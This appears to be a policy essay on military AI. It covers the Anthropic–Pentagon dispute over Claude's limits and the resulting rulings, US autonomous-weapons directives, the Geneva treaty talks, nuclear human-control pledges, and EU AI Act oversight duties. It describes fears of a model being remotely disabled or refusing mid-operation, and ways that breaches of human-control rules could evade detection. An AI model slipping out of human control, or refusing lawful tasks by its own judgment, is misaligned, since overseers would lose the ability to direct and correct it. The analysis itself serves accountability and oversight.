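Anthropic's objection on weapons was that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not consider Claude reliable enough. The company said it had offered joint research to make its models more reliable, and it repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

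The department's main argument was that no supplier should have a veto over its decisions. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the department had other suppliers and that none of them would ever hold such a veto. The department also feared that the restrictions could make Claude fail in combat. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during an operation. He later declared that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception.

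If Michael's account of that meeting is right, the objection is serious, because an officer with 25 seconds to approve a shot has no time to phone a supplier. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a broader case for the department. Thayer writes that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its technology creates uncertainty for the missions that depend on it.

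Much less evidence supported the fear of a remote shutdown. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or switch off a model once the department had it, and that the department tests each new version before using it. Neither side seems to have published an error rate, so the public could not tell how unreliable Claude was in this role or what result would have satisfied Anthropic.

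The department refused to rule out fully autonomous weapons, but Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying in February that it had no wish to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement".

If a contractor had broken Anthropic's terms by connecting Claude to a drone that picked its own targets, Anthropic would probably not have found out unless someone inside the department or the contractor told it. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or enforce the limit technically.

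Anthropic once raised concerns with its partner Palantir about its technology's role in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to media reports cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use. Michael still listed the inquiry among his reasons for distrust, even though asking was about the only way Anthropic could look for a breach.

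### Two courts and the terms that rivals accepted

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts, with opposite results.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | A procurement provision from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
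| Ruling | The government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views | The department acted lawfully, by two votes to one |

The Washington majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that its motives were irrelevant. The judges reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department cannot keep using an old version forever. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), they also took seriously the possibility that "overly constrained" models could shut down during important operations.

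Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had not meant the law to apply to a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly, and warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. If the majority's interpretation stands, a developer that writes a safety limit into a defence contract and enforces it may lose its defence business.

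Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials, including two former national security advisers, backed the request. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

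The petition still appears to be pending in December, and the label remains in force under the 2018 law. Meanwhile, the department has been replacing Claude. In June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that it had tested models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that in September the department expected to have all its classified work off Claude by October.

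Those rivals accepted some form of the lawful-use standard. xAI reportedly did so without exceptions. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic and published some of the terms. Those terms bar the department from using OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Department policy does not require a person to approve each shot, so the clause forbids little by itself.

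OpenAI also said it would supply its models only through the cloud and would not install them on drones or other devices in the field. This is probably the more useful limit, because a drone that has lost its radio link cannot use a model in a data centre, whatever the contract permits. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the agreed safeguards "safety theater".

Outsiders can seldom check any of this, because most of the contracts are secret. The Intercept had to sue to get the records behind *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

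### The Pentagon's own approval process

The department issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in 2017 and 2023. The 2023 version appears to be still in force. President Trump's deadline for an update passed in early September, but it is unclear whether a new version has come out, so anyone relying on a clause should check the document's date.

The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to review and approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before forces receive it. They check, among other things, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, that engineers have tested it in realistic conditions, and that its design lets people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

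Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from these reviews, as are supervised weapons that defend a staffed base or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, provided they do not target people. If the invented system belonged to the US military and an officer could stop each shot, it might qualify for the second exemption, although lawyers could dispute whether a city counts as a base. The deputy secretary may also waive the reviews when the military need is urgent. A weapon that could shoot down an airliner might therefore never undergo them.

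A programme office could break the directive by calling a weapon semi-autonomous when its software chooses the targets. Testers and lawyers inside the department would be most likely to notice. Congress might notice later, since it requires the department to report any change to the directive and to report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. But a secretary who finds the directive inconvenient can sign a new one instead of breaking it.

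### Definitions and Deveraux's proposal

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, recommends updating the Pentagon's definitions instead of replacing them. How a weapon is defined affects which weapons a promise covers. Parnell spoke of weapons without human involvement, while the directive's definition also includes weapons that a person supervises.

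Deveraux (2026) argues in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, that people always control autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. If so, a contract that used Parnell's phrase to ban weapons "without human involvement" would ban nothing. The ICRC's definition, which depends on who chooses the specific target, is more useful for setting limits.

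Deveraux argues more persuasively that the directive has detailed rules for developing a weapon but few for a commander who wants to use one. The monograph proposes four requirements to fill this gap. The breaches in the last column are illustrations.

| Requirement | What Deveraux proposes | A possible breach |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | People who plan or launch such missions take special training and hold a recorded qualification | An unqualified staff plans a mission |
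| Authority | A certified staff completes the planning for a lawful strike before the commander releases the weapon | The commander launches first and fills in the plan later |
| Restrictions | A checklist makes the unit set limits for each mission, such as types of target | The weapon attacks something outside the list |
| Accountability | Units report and investigate unintended engagements, perhaps through a database like the one for aviation mishaps | A strike hits the wrong target and no report follows |

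This scheme is attractive because most breaches would leave a gap in the paperwork that an inspector could find without understanding the software. The mishap database could also supply a count of errors, which the public record lacks, to compare with the number of missions. However, the scheme sets no limit on the error rate, so a unit could complete every form for a weapon that errs far too often. Deveraux also warns against keeping the authority to launch at unnecessarily high levels.

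Deveraux also cites mines as a precedent for leaving part of the killing to a machine. The precedent is awkward because mines kept killing civilians long after the wars ended, and most states have since banned anti-personnel mines.

### A new command, and Britain's missing count

The Pentagon plans to put its drone programmes under a single headquarters, the US Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's first operations. The memo gives the command the mission to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". The mission statement contains nothing about review or civilian harm.

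A new command like this needs authorisation from Congress, which could attach conditions. For example, it could require a mishap database run by someone outside the command, because a headquarters under orders to field drones quickly is a poor judge of its own mistakes. But the memo also lets the defense secretary delegate existing authorities if Congress passes no law.

Britain intends to link its sensors and weapons in a "digital targeting web" by 2027. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, raises concerns about human control in the British plans and about the Ministry of Defence's failure to record civilian harm. The ministry has acknowledged one civilian death from years of air strikes on Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. If the ministry does not look for civilian deaths in strikes planned by its own people, it is unlikely to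 notice more of them when software helps choose the targets.

### The Geneva conference

A treaty could bind many armed forces at once. In November 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so each has a veto.

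Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. According to Jurist, most participating governments held that the existing laws of war were not designed for machines that choose targets. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states on this side in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though Jurist says the figure includes states that were only open to negotiating.

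The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and cited an earlier paper in which it said it wanted the talks to balance humanitarian concerns against national defence interests.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the text shrank over the week.

| When | What states would agree to do |
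|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term nobody could explain |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". A group of government experts will now draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and only afterwards will states decide whether it will be legally binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a treaty. Its blog post *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on 3 December, calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

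Russia's legal argument has some merit. An army that fires indiscriminately at civilians breaks the law whether a soldier or a program picks the target. But existing law does not specify how long a weapon may search or how large an area it may cover. It also deals poorly with error, since a war crime generally requires intent or recklessness, and a misclassification may involve neither.

Løvold concludes that states wanting rules will have to seek them elsewhere. A group of governments did this for landmines in 1997, negotiating a separate ban after talks in the same convention had produced only weak limits the year before. More than 160 states joined, but the United States and Russia never did. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave, because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty made without the main military powers can still change what most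 countries do, but members may leave once the limits become a burden.

A breach of a treaty on autonomous weapons would also be harder to detect than a mine, because a change of software could let a drone that had waited for an operator's approval attack without it. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could draw conclusions about the Russian drones partly because the memory was unencrypted. A more careful army would leave investigators less to examine. A ban on targeting people might be easier to police than a general duty of human control, because the pattern of victims would provide some evidence even without the code.

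### Human control of nuclear launch

Nuclear powers have found it easier to promise human control over nuclear weapons than over less destructive ones. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep people in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them. A US law enacted in December 2024 made it national policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision. Russia has made no comparable pledge.

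The 2022 pledge is broader than the statement by Biden and Xi because it also covers the information on which a leader acts. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If an AI system produced such a warning today and a president had a few minutes to respond, a human would still decide, as Biden and Xi agreed. But like an air defence officer who sees only the word "hostile", the president would have only the system's conclusion to act on.

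No inspector checks these statements of policy. Arms control inspectors have counted missiles and launchers, but they do not read launch software. In 1985 the Soviet Union put into service a system called Perimeter, which could pass on launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership. A few officers in a bunker apparently still made the final decision. The Western public learned of the system in 1993. A state that removed such officers could probably keep the change secret for as long, with only its own military staff knowing.

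The promise may have been easy to make because it requires giving up so little. Few leaders want to lose control of their own arsenal, and a human decision takes up a small part of a missile's flight time. A similar promise about drone defence would require giving up more.

### The EU's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties come closer to meeting the conditions for a real check than the directive's requirement of "appropriate levels" of judgment, although the Act sets no minimum time for a review and no error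 rate.

The duty does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026 for a list of sensitive uses, including safety components in road traffic and in water, gas and electricity supply, and in August 2027 for AI inside products that already need a safety assessment, such as many medical devices. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

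Even then, Article 14 will not cover several of the systems most likely to kill bystanders. Cars and civil aircraft remain under their own safety laws, and the EU is supposed to add the Act's requirements to those laws over time. The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover the invented air defence system. If the airport used the same software to manage civil traffic, the exclusion would not apply to that use.

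Suppose that in 2028 an electricity company lets an AI system cut off districts during shortages. It appoints one overseer, who watches eight screens and may not reverse a cut without a manager's consent. The company would be in breach, but officials might not visit beforehand, because the maker assesses its own compliance for most of the listed uses. The overseer would know about the breach, but a regulator might learn of it only after someone on a home ventilator had died. The maker would have to report the incident within ten days of becoming aware of it. The regulator could then demand the system's logs and impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

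A permit gives a regulator a faster remedy. California suspended Cruise's driverless cars 22 days after a crash. The Act has the advantage of covering companies that don't need a permit.

### A clause for the invented city

The authority could write into its permit that an officer "shall exercise appropriate judgment" over every shot. Nobody could establish a breach of that clause, because any officer who was awake could claim to have complied. It would do better with something like this:

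*The system may fire without approval only after an officer has declared a raid, and only at tracks that both radars place below 500 metres and 60 metres per second.*

A clerk could check this against records of the time of the declaration, the time of the shot and the two radar tracks. The records should go straight to the civil aviation regulator, which has no stake in the battery's success and can compare them with air traffic control's data. The contract with the supplier should give the authority the right to inspect updates before installing them. It should not let the supplier switch the system off remotely, since an enemy who broke into the supplier's network could then do the same.

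The authority also has to decide who may change the clause. If the commander can change it alone, the clause is only as strong as Directive 3000.09. If only the legislature can, the crew may have to break it during an unforeseen attack. The permit could instead let the commander suspend the limit for 48 hours and require immediate notice to the regulator and the airlines. The limit would then return automatically unless the legislature voted to extend the suspension.
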